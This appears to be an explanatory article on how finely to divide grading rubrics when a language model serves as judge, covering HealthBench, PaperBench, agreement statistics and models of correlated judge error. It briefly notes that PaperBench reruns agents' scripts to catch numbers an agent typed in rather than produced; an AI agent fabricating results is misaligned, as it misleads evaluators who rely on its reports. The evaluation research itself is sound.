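# Rubric detail and judge capability: how finely to divide grading when a language model does the judging

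## What does it mean to make a rubric finer or coarser?

A rubric is a written standard for grading work that has no single right answer, such as an essay, a medical explanation or a piece of research code. It usually lists what good work should contain and how many points each item is worth. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark more consistently. Since about 2023, researchers have also given them to language models to grade the output of other language models, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The main attraction is lower cost. In medicine, for example, physicians can write weighted criteria once and a model can apply them to any number of answers (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026, *Are We Grading Properly?*).

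Making a rubric "finer" or "coarser" can mean several different changes to how it divides the grading, and experiments often make more than one of them at once.

### One answer, graded twice

HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, includes a message from someone in labour at a small rural health post with no advanced equipment or surgery unit. The user asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric for this message, printed in *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), has fourteen criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points.

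Suppose a model replies in two paragraphs. The first says that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer if anything goes wrong, names heavy bleeding and stalled labour as warning signs, and stresses that time is critical. The second explains how the user can rotate the baby's shoulders if they get stuck.

In holistic grading, the judge (the language model that does the grading) gives this reply one overall mark, say 4 out of 5. In itemised grading, it decides on each criterion separately, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. Here are six of the fourteen criteria, shortened, with the verdicts this reply would earn.

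| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise | 10 | yes |
| Names serious warning signs | 9 | yes |
| Stresses that time is critical | 9 | yes |
| Says what to do if the umbilical cord slips out first | 7 | no |
| Says what to do about heavy bleeding after the birth | 7 | no |
| Advises manoeuvres that a person in labour cannot perform alone | −10 | yes |

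The reply earns 28 of 42 possible points and loses 10, for a score of 43%. This is a poor mark, but the holistic judge gave the same reply a good one. That judge may have missed the second paragraph, or it may have detected the bad advice but given more weight to the transfer instructions. Its single mark doesn't show which.

These methods also go by other names. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a minimal yes-or-no question. Itemised grading covers both the analytic and atomic forms.

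### Five separate choices

Specification detail is how much of the standard the evaluator writes down. The holistic judge above might have received only an instruction to mark from 1 to 5, or a page of guidance, and returned one mark either way. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health assistants that talk to patients, gives its judge detailed guidance for grading conversational quality. The judge gives the whole conversation one score from 1 to 5, but the prompt describes the levels in words and covers unusual cases, such as a conversation too short to assess, which gets a 4.

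Holistic grading need not be vague, though this is easy to miss when reading results. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that their simplest method usually graded best. That method simplified the procedure to one request that returned one score, but the prompt still contained the full scoring guide that the human experts had used.

Verdict granularity is the number of separate decisions the judge makes about one piece of work. It can change while the rubric's wording stays almost the same. A judge that reads the six criteria above makes one decision if it answers only whether the reply passes overall, and six if it writes yes or no beside each criterion in the same response.

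Dixit and Hosseini tried a change of this sort on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations. Physicians had written some of the criteria as bundles, with phrases such as "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each bundle into separate items, divided its points equally among them, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. On conversations with such a bundle, scores fell by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, depending on the answering model and the judge. Splitting the bundles that required "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 points. The split changed the credit for meeting part of a bundle but not the medical content. The six models they compared kept the same ranking, so the effect matters more to people who read the scores as absolute than to those who only want to know which model is best.

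A judge can give six verdicts in one call (a single request to the model) or in six. The standard HealthBench prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints, takes one call per criterion. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, puts the entire rubric into a single call, and the judge returns a list of the items that fail. Both methods give every criterion its own verdict. Adding judges multiplies the calls. With *Autorubric*, a grading framework by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), two judges and six criteria require twelve calls. A judge can also divide the grading within one call. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four designs that each used one call and returned one final label. In three of them, the judge first broke a text into individual claims and checked each one. The instructions for the fourth prohibited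 this.

Another choice is how much of the work the judge sees at once. This choice hardly arises for a two-paragraph reply, but it does for a large code repository. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), where AI agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, the judge sees only the ten files it has ranked as most relevant to the criterion at hand. A judge with room for the whole repository could apply the same criteria and give the same number of verdicts, but those verdicts could differ because it saw more. For example, a judge shown only the first paragraph of the reply about labour could not find the bad advice in the second.

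Each verdict also needs a scale, which may have two levels or a hundred. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, followed one criterion, the fluency of a news summary, through several papers that reused the same benchmark. The original human raters scored it from 1 to 5, while language models in the later papers scored it from 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100.

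More levels can record smaller differences, but they also give a judge more chances to be off by one level. In one test by Rao and Callison-Burch, a judge matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, in 87% of cases. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly in 38 to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85 to 93%. The number of levels may not explain the difference, since factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness.

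Studies seldom vary only one of these things at a time. Dhole and Agichtein had judges pick the better of two health answers under four conditions: with no rubric, with five general headings such as accuracy and completeness, with criteria from a pool of 37 that many questions share, and with criteria written for the particular question. The question-specific criteria worked best. But the judge without a rubric gave a single score, while in the other conditions it made a separate decision for each criterion. The result is a good reason to prefer question-specific criteria to no rubric, but it doesn't separate the effect of the added detail from that of the added decisions.

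### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent grades stay when the judge, the run or the wording changes, and validity is how well they track the quality the evaluation is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, and link poor reliability to random error and poor validity to systematic error.

Suppose three judges each give the reply about labour 5 out of 5, and give it the same score the next day. A midwife then gives it 2 because the second paragraph recommends something that a person in labour cannot do. The three judges agreed perfectly, but they all made the same mistake, and comparing their scores would never reveal it.

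Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, warns that "judges can agree and all be wrong". As a safeguard, Lin included a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers among the exams to be graded. The blank sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. This check is sensible, but it covers only the two ends of the scale, and most of the difficulty in grading lies with answers that are partly right.

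Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested for the problem more directly by editing scientific claims. Some edits changed only the style. Others changed the substance, so that a claim went further beyond its evidence or was stated more firmly, and human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. Across seven judges, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the style edits, as it should, but changed after only 31.9% of the substantive edits. The paper compares such judges to a thermometer fixed at one reading. They would do very well on a test of reliability alone.

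The usual test of validity is a comparison with gold labels, which are verdicts from human experts.

### Measures of agreement and error

Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the gold labels. When Rao and Callison-Burch had a model grade college chemistry answers, it got 639 of 819 yes-or-no decisions right, an accuracy of 78.0%.

Accuracy can flatter a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 criteria are unmet, a judge that always answers "no" is 90% accurate and has not found a single met criterion. F1 guards against this. It combines precision (of the criteria the judge marked as met, how many really were) with recall (of the criteria that really were met, how many the judge found):

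F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that always answers "no" has a recall of zero, so its F1 is also zero. A perfect F1 is 1, and the judge in *MA-Bench* reached 0.82 when 190 of its verdicts were compared with those of four human planners.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Two judges who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance, so kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

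kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Rao and Callison-Burch had two models apply the same criteria to research reports, and the models agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts. Kappa was only 0.53, and the two figures together imply that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. Experts do not always have a high kappa either. In *MA-Bench*, their mean was 0.43, while the judge's was 0.54. Gold labels therefore contain some error too, so a mismatch with them is not always the judge's mistake.

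For scores on a longer scale, some studies use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than differences between the judges. At 1 the judges are interchangeable, and at 0 the score depends entirely on who graded. The correlation can be low even when judges give similar scores, as Lin shows with two groups of exam questions. It was 0.953 on questions with one criterion and at least three levels, but 0.466 on questions for which the examiners had published no rubric or only a reference answer. Yet the typical gap between the highest and lowest judge was slightly smaller in the second group, at 0.080 of full marks against 0.092. The correlation was low there because the judges had given nearly every answer the same mark, so the scores contained very little real difference between answers. Rubrics with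 only two levels can raise the correlation. They produced 0.983 in the same study, and Lin regards that agreement as largely automatic.

Normalised mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. Dev and colleagues needed it because their benchmarks used different scales, including 1 to 6, 0 to 3 and 0 to 6. Their best judge on school essays had an error of 0.119, which is less than one mark on the six-point scale. Three people without special training in writing had an error of 0.159.

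Kappa and the intraclass correlation measure only reliability when the judges are not compared with an expert. Accuracy, F1 and the error measure as Dev and colleagues use it compare the judge with gold labels from experts, so they are evidence of validity to the extent that the experts are right.

### The question

Starace and colleagues divided the *PaperBench* rubrics into many small requirements partly because smaller requirements are easier for the judge to grade. They expect automated judges to improve, and a more capable judge might benefit less from a finer rubric.

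Testing whether a finer rubric helps a stronger judge less than a weaker one takes at least four measurements: each judge with a coarser and a finer rubric, all on the same work and against the same gold labels. Suppose the finer rubric raises the weaker judge's accuracy from 60% to 75% and the stronger judge's from 80% to 84%. The finer rubric's advantage is then 15 points for the weaker judge but only 4 for the stronger one. If the stronger judge had instead gone from 80% to 95%, the advantage would have been the same for both. A study with only one judge, or only one rubric, cannot distinguish these outcomes. If a judge is already close to perfect, almost no room is left for any rubric to help, so a small gain may reflect an easy task more than a capable judge.

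The answer may also differ between senses of "finer". A capable judge might not need to read that a prolapsed cord is an emergency, but still grade better when it has to give a separate verdict on whether the reply mentions this.

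## Where does the claim that better judges need less detail come from?

The claim comes from two sentences in an appendix to *PaperBench*, which Starace and colleagues published at OpenAI in April 2025. They had spent weeks on each of 20 rubrics and hoped that better judges would make some of this work unnecessary. The paper also describes a small experiment on grading in larger pieces, but that experiment doesn't test the claim.

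### How *PaperBench* divides a replication

The agents in *PaperBench* try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from the 2024 ICML conference. An agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but it does not see the rubric and may not use the authors' code. It has to write all the code itself, including a script that runs the experiments. Starace and colleagues then run this script on a fresh machine, which helps them tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

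The rubric for each paper is a tree. Its top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper, and each level below splits a requirement into smaller ones. In the rubric for one reinforcement-learning paper, a path leads from the whole paper to its methods, then to the model architecture, the encoder-decoder network and the encoder. The path ends at a leaf, a requirement that isn't split further. This leaf requires the encoder to sort the reward into 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down.

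The judge marks each leaf 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

score = sum of (weight × score below) / sum of weights

A requirement with one passing part of weight 3 and one failing part of weight 1 scores 3/4. The same calculation repeats up the tree, and the top score is the agent's result. The weights represent importance, which may have little to do with difficulty.

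Starace and colleagues kept dividing their rubrics until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 leaves, an average of 416 per paper, with a range of 69 to 1,963. At 15 minutes per leaf, an average paper would take 104 hours to grade. Experts needed only tens of hours, so they must have checked many leaves in well under 15 minutes.

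Small leaves are easier to grade, and they also let the benchmark record partial progress. Each leaf tests whether the code is correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. Replication requires only that the results match, so a rubric could consist of result leaves alone. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main test with 21.0% overall, scored 35.4% on the code leaves and only 0.7% on the result leaves. With result leaves alone, it would have been almost indistinguishable from the agents that scored zero. Even with a perfect judge, evaluators would need some way to record partial progress.

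### How the judge grades one leaf

To grade the leaf about the 32 bins, the judge needs the right part of the agent's code. If all the code and documentation fit in the judge's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), the judge gets everything. Otherwise it gets only the ten most relevant files.

The prompt also contains the paper, the clarifications and some requirements from earlier in the tree, with an instruction not to grade those earlier requirements. The judge describes what a correct implementation would look like, compares the files with this description, and gives a score of 0 or 1. GPT-4o then extracts the score from the judge's answer. For a leaf about results, the judge gets the output files and the log instead of the source code.

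The judge repeats these steps for every leaf. On average, this uses about 50 million tokens (word fragments) of input per paper, or about 120,000 per leaf.

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues built *JudgeEval*, a set of partial replications of five papers that people had graded leaf by leaf. They ran the judge with five OpenAI models and measured its F1 score against the human grades.

| Judge model | F1, all leaves | Code | Execution | Results | Cost per paper |
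|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

All the models used the same finely divided rubrics, yet their scores were far apart. GPT-4o mini did only slightly better than random marking, which means that small, precise requirements were not enough to make a weak judge accurate. It did much better on the result leaves, where the judge compares output with a stated finding. GPT-4o mini trailed o1 by 0.10 on result leaves and 0.30 on execution leaves. How much a stronger judge helps seems to depend on the kind of criterion as well as its size.

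Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini for their main experiments because it was nearly as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. They estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. All these scores are now out of date, because the models are from 2024 and January 2025 and evaluators in late 2026 have much stronger ones to choose from.

*JudgeEval* varies the judge and keeps the rubric fixed, so it supplies only half of the comparison needed to test the claim.

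### The remark about more reliable judges

In a discussion of future work, Starace and colleagues write that the more one can rely on the judge, "the less fine-grained your rubric's task decomposition needs to be". This could save effort as judges become more capable. Starace and colleagues leave the trade-off between specification and delegation to later research.

They give no further argument, but the 15-minute rule suggests one. The rule ties the size of a leaf to how much a grader can check reliably. If a judge could reliably check an hour's worth of material, the leaves could be larger. If it could assess a whole replication at once, it might need only the statement at the top of the tree.

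This argument works only if "reliable" means accurate and not just consistent. Even then, it supports dividing the grading into fewer pieces better than it supports specifying less. In the same appendix, Starace and colleagues describe two problems with grading a replication. The work is complex, so they divide it. The task is also underspecified, because a paper doesn't make clear which of its results matter most or how much each is worth, so they asked the original authors. They add that many other rubrics for the same papers would have been just as valid.

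A better judge could help with the complexity, since it might check the whole encoder at once and notice an error in the bins without a separate leaf for them. But it cannot work out from the paper alone that the methods should have a weight of 3. It could choose a sensible weight, which may be good enough for a single grade. If another judge chose a different but equally sensible weight, though, the same replication would get different scores. An evaluator who wants to compare scores across judges or over time still has to write such choices down.

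### The pruning experiment

The experiment on larger pieces is in another appendix, and its purpose was to save money. Starace and colleagues had already made a cheaper version of the benchmark, which keeps only the code leaves and costs about $10 per paper to grade. That version ignores whether the code runs, so they also tried "pruning" the full rubric:

1. They chose a depth in the tree and left everything above it unchanged.
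2. Below that depth, they joined the text of each branch, including all its leaves, into one long item.
3. The judge gave each long item a single score between 0 and 1, instead of marking every leaf as pass or fail.
4. They compared the final score with the score from the unpruned rubric and with the human grade.

They plotted results for one submission, an attempt to replicate a reinforcement-learning paper called *RICE*, whose full rubric has 361 leaves. The judge was o3-mini, and they repeated the grading three times. With pruning at depth 3, the final score was already close to the unpruned one, and grading cost a tenth as much. Starace and colleagues say that the judge's performance fell only slightly, but they call the results preliminary and report unsatisfactory performance in other cases, which they do not plot. They still expect evaluators to grade whole branches more often as models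 improve.

The experiment made the verdicts coarser but kept the detail in the specification. The long items still contained the text of every leaf, including the instruction for computing the 32 bins or its equivalent in *RICE*. Someone still had to write the full tree before it could be pruned, so this method reduces computing costs but saves none of the labour that the remark was about. To test the remark, Starace and colleagues would have had to delete the text of the leaves and see whether the judge could still grade without it.

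They would also have had to vary the judge, but they used only o3-mini. The change of scale complicates things further because a judge scoring between 0 and 1 decides how much partial credit to give within a branch, whereas the full rubric calculates it from fixed weights.

Comparing only final scores can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose two branches have equal weight and each deserves 0.5. A judge that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 gets both branches wrong but the total right. An accurate total for one submission is therefore weak evidence that the judge understood the long items.

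### How later benchmarks set the level of detail

By 2026, some evaluators were asking judges for far fewer verdicts. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces *Replica*, a set of 310 tasks in which an agent has one hour to reproduce a single figure from a paper. The judge is also a coding agent, running GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes in the workspace, where it can read the code and the record of the first agent's actions, look at the original figure and rerun experiments.

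It then gives five scores between 0 and 1, and their average is the grade. The scores cover how closely the figure matches the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted with scientific integrity.

The drop from 416 leaves to five scores comes with a much smaller task, one figure instead of a whole paper. The judge can also run code, while the *PaperBench* judge only reads files. Much of the detail remains in the descriptions of the score levels. A language model writes a separate rubric for each task, including one for a figure from a paper on boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. In that rubric, an agent gets 0 for implementation if it fits a completely different model to different data, 0.5 if it uses the right data but trees with several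 splits, and 1 if it uses single-split trees and builds the curves from them correctly.

*ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark of replication in the social and behavioural sciences, puts its detail into a reference answer drawn from human researchers' earlier attempts to replicate the same studies. The judge compares the agent's plan with the researchers' registered plan, and the agent's interpretation of the results with their final report. A separate measure records only whether the agent and the researchers reached the same conclusion about the study. Where human replications already exist, using them as references may save much of the work of writing criteria.

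*Into the Unknown* (2026) kept the older method of arranging pass/fail criteria in a tree. Its agents write follow-up papers to recent research in the sciences, and the judge, GPT-6 Astra, applies about 79 criteria to each submission. As a check, scientists whose papers had served as starting points criticised the agents' follow-ups. Depending on the group of criticisms, between 75% and 100% were covered by at least one criterion. The benchmark's creators suggest turning new criticisms into further criteria as agents improve. If they do, this rubric will become finer even as judges improve, contrary to what the remark suggests, because better agents make mistakes that the old criteria do not cover.

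These benchmarks differ in the work being graded, the judge and the rubric, so we can infer little from the number of verdicts in each about how much detail a better judge needs.

### How well the newer judges agree

Scores against human labels are hard to compare across benchmarks for the same reason. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), which grades research plans with yes-or-no questions, GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937. Two human annotators had agreed on 88.4% of the answers, and a third settled the rest. All the judges were too lenient, wrongly answering "yes" more often than "no". *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on building user interfaces, reported an F1 of 0.825 on 726 pass/fail criteria, slightly below o1's 2025 score on *JudgeEval*. A written plan is probably easier to check than a working interface, so the lower score does not mean that judges had stopped improving.

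Falck and colleagues made a more direct comparison, with one judge and two amounts of detail. GPT-5.5 graded the same attempts using either a task-specific rubric or a fixed general prompt similar to the human raters' instructions. On ten tasks, 19 people with doctoral training ranked six attempts from best to worst, giving 76 rankings. Falck and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The last column below shows the approximate share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, calculated from tau assuming no ties.

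| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the judge with the task's rubric | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of the judge with the general prompt | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Judge with the task's rubric and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Judge with the general prompt and a person | 0.15 | 58% |

The detailed rubric made the judge much more consistent, but brought it only slightly closer to human opinion. Falck and colleagues picked tasks on which the two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may well be higher. When the two versions ranked a pair of attempts in opposite orders, people sided with the detailed rubric 63% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

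The judge with the detailed rubric did better when it scored one agent clearly above the others. In another study, Falck and colleagues selected cases in which this judge scored their own agent at least 0.2 above both competitors. People ranked that agent first in 29 of 41 cases, about twice as often as expected by chance.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) supports the same conclusion for other kinds of work. A language model clarified the scoring guidelines of three existing benchmarks without seeing the human labels. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with one another, but no more with people. More detail can make grades more reliable without making them more valid, even when the judge is a recent model.

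Detailed criteria also do not make strong judges interchangeable. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to regrade 30 submissions from *Into the Unknown* with the same prompt and rubric that GPT-6 Astra had used, although the software around the model and its access to files differed. Each judge repeated its own verdicts on at least 93% of the criteria, but the two agreed with each other on 82.3%, with a kappa of 0.51. On the criteria about research integrity, they agreed on 81.2%, but kappa was only 0.38 because chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not have people settle the disagreements, so nobody knows which judge was right more often.

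The disagreements had a large effect on the final results. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 submissions on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed 6, although the share of integrity criteria they failed differed by only 5.4 percentage points on average. The gap widened because a submission must meet all of the roughly 18 integrity criteria to pass. If a submission had a 90% chance of meeting each one independently, it would pass all 18 only 15% of the time. At 95%, it would pass 40% of the time. *PaperBench* averages its leaves, so a five-point change across all of them would move the final score by five points.

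## Why would dividing a judgement make it more accurate, and when would it not?

Dividing a judgement can help in two ways. A small question may be easier to answer than a large one, and when a fixed rule averages many answers, some of the mistakes cancel out.

Psychologists studied both effects in people long before anyone used language models as judges. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave one group of people a problem and another group the same problem in parts. The group given the parts judged better, and the division helped most when people knew little about the subject. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, had people rate six imaginary jobs twice, two weeks apart, at four levels of detail, from one overall rating to twelve specific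 ones. With more ratings, a job's total score changed less between sessions, although each further division helped less than the last. The correlation between the two sessions did not improve significantly, so finer ratings may not make people's order of preference more consistent.

### A simple model of judge error

Suppose a piece of work meets a share *p* of *N* equally weighted criteria, and the judge is right about each one with probability *a*. The work earns a point for a met criterion if the judge is right, and for an unmet criterion if the judge is wrong:

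expected score = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

Suppose a submission meets 20% of its 400 criteria (*p* = 0.20, *N* = 400), and the judge marks each criterion correctly with probability *a* = 0.83, whether or not it is met. This is roughly the scale of *PaperBench*, where o3-mini had an F1 of 0.83, although F1 is not the same as accuracy. The expected score is 0.166 from criteria that are met plus 0.136 from criteria that are not, or about 0.30, which is ten points above the true score of 0.20. The score is too high because most of the criteria are unmet, so the judge has more chances to award a point wrongly than to withhold one wrongly. The two kinds of mistake would balance if the submission met half the criteria, and the score would be too low if it met more than half.

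*N* does not appear in this formula, so adding criteria does nothing about the bias. It does reduce random variation. If the judge's mistakes are independent of one another, then:

variance of the score = a(1 − a) / N

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.019 in the example. But mistakes on the same piece of work may be linked. A judge that misunderstands how some code is organised could be too harsh on dozens of criteria at once. If *r* is the correlation between the errors that any two verdicts add to the score, then:

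variance of the score = [a(1 − a) / N] × [1 + (N − 1)r]

With *r* = 0.1, the standard error rises more than sixfold, to 0.12. The table gives the results for other numbers of criteria. The true score is always 0.20.

| Criteria | Expected score | Standard error, independent mistakes | Standard error, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.119 | 0.164 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.059 | 0.131 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.120 |
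| 4,000 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.119 |

Going from 40 criteria to 4,000 helps a great deal in the third column and hardly at all in the fourth. *N* linked verdicts are equivalent to N / [1 + (N − 1)r] independent ones, which can never exceed 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.1, 400 criteria are equivalent to just under ten independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to a judge that rates one item repeatedly, and finds that ten ratings are equivalent to between one and two independent ones.

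Bias matters less to someone who only wants to rank works, because a work that meets 30% of the criteria still has a higher expected score (0.37) than one that meets 20%. Linked mistakes matter more. With 400 criteria and independent mistakes, the better work would score higher about 99% of the time. With *r* = 0.1, this falls to about 65%, assuming that the errors are roughly normal and that the judge's shared mistakes on one work are independent of those on the other. If the judge made the same mistakes on both, they would largely cancel out.

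An evaluator who knows the judge's accuracy can also correct the bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating it from a sample with human labels and then solving the first formula for *p*:

p = [score − (1 − a)] / (2a − 1)

In the example, this is (0.302 − 0.17) / 0.66, which gives back 0.20. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance. At 55% accuracy, the evaluator divides by 0.1, which makes any random error in the score ten times larger.

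### How real judges differ from the model

The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all work. If that were true, a blank submission would score 17%, but the blank sheets in Lin's exam study all scored zero. Judges probably make most of their mistakes on work that is partly right.

The formula also assumes that the judge is as likely to miss a met criterion as to accept an unmet one. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. The answers were built from prepared sentences, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge was wrong only 4.7% of the time, but it accepted 10.4% of the missing items and rejected only 0.1% of those present. At these rates, a work that met 20% of its criteria would score 28%. A judge with the same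 accuracy on that work, but equal rates of both mistakes, would give it 25%. More general versions of the formula, such as the one in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), therefore use separate accuracies for met and unmet criteria.

Accuracy alone can hide this kind of bias. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models marked 600 answers as right or wrong under several judge designs. The design rarely affected accuracy, but detailed prompts cut leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

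### The Spearman–Brown formula

Test designers have a classical version of the argument for more criteria. In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for how a test's reliability depends on its length. If one item has reliability ρ, then *N* such items together have reliability:

R = Nρ / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

ρ is the correlation between two items' scores across many works. In Zhu's set of answers, it averaged 0.098. That gives a reliability of 0.52 for ten items, 0.68 for twenty and 0.98 for 400.

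The formula assumes that all the items measure the same quality, measure it equally well, and have independent errors. Rubrics often break the first two assumptions. *PaperBench*, for instance, mixes leaves about code with leaves about results, and agents do far better on the code.

Breaking the third assumption is more dangerous because it can make a judge look better than it is. If a judge likes an answer and is generous on every item, the items become more correlated. The formula counts any correlation between items as a sign that they measure the same real quality, so *R* goes up.

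Zhu found a similar effect with a closely related coefficient. It was 0.523 for the correct verdicts and would have fallen to about 0.470 if the judge's mistakes had been independent. The mistakes were in fact linked, and the coefficient was 0.522. By this measure, the judge looked as reliable as one that made no mistakes, and an evaluator without the correct verdicts could not have told the two apart.

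The same ambiguity affects other rubrics whose scores rise and fall together. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.45 among five criteria that were supposed to be distinct, and concludes that they probably measure two or three underlying factors. The criteria may really overlap, or the graders may have let one impression affect all five.

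### How strongly are a judge's mistakes linked?

Zhu measured an average correlation of 0.063 between mistakes on different items of the same answer. Even this small correlation raised the variance in the number of mistakes per answer to 0.72, from the 0.47 expected if mistakes were independent. Part of the increase came from a few difficult items, since five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes. Allowing for each item's own error rate gives an expected variance of 0.59. The rest of the increase reflects mistakes clustering in particular answers.

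If the same correlation held across 400 criteria, they would be worth about 15 independent ones. This estimate is rough because criteria about distant parts of a large project may be less closely linked than ten items about one paragraph. Zhu's correlation also measures only whether mistakes occur together, not whether they raise or lower the score. Here they add up because nearly all of them raise it. If a judge made mistakes in both directions, some would cancel out.

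Scores for separate skills are more strongly correlated in essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 Brazilian exam essays on five skills. After adjustment for the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each skill, the average correlation between the five scores was 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. At a correlation of 0.26, five scores are worth about 2.4 independent ones. Some of this correlation may reflect real relationships between the skills that the adjustment missed.

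Education researchers call this a halo effect, and human markers show it too. In Sunkavalli's closest comparison, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two trained people. Asking for each skill's score in a separate call roughly halved the effect among six cheaper models. This fits with the finding in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) that a verdict can change with the other criteria in the prompt.

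The judges in the essay study also differed in severity. Their average marks were up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Averaging repeated calls made each judge's marks steadier but still less accurate than human marks.

Adding other judges helps less than one might expect because they may repeat the first judge's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was worth 2.18 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten were worth 3.51, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. More capable models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. These are correlations between judges, not between criteria,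 so they do not measure *r*.

### When every requirement must hold

Averaging works for rubrics that give partial credit. If a work must meet every requirement to pass, as with the integrity criteria in *Into the Unknown*, mistakes accumulate instead. If a judge checks each of ten requirements with 95% accuracy and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it checks all ten correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

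A flawless work would therefore fail about 40% of the time. The opposite mistake is much rarer. A work with one flaw passes only if the judge misses that flaw and gets the other nine requirements right, which happens about 3% of the time. To pass 95% of flawless works, the judge would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each requirement. A single overall decision could easily be more accurate than ten checks here, if it passed more than 60% of flawless works without passing many more flawed ones.

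Linked mistakes do less harm under this rule. If the judge is always either right about all ten requirements or wrong about all ten, a flawless answer passes 95% of the time. It also matters whether the judge tends to pass requirements wrongly or fail them wrongly. With Zhu's error rates and independent mistakes, 99% of flawless answers would pass, but so would 10% of answers with one item missing.

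Some facts are useful only together, and splitting them into separate criteria gives credit for something worthless. *Rubricon* (2026) advises rubric writers to split a criterion such as "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters", because an answer can deserve credit for half of it. But if a question asks for the coordinates of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo, the longitude and latitude can stay in one criterion, because a longitude alone doesn't locate the palace.

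### Missing criteria and wrong weights

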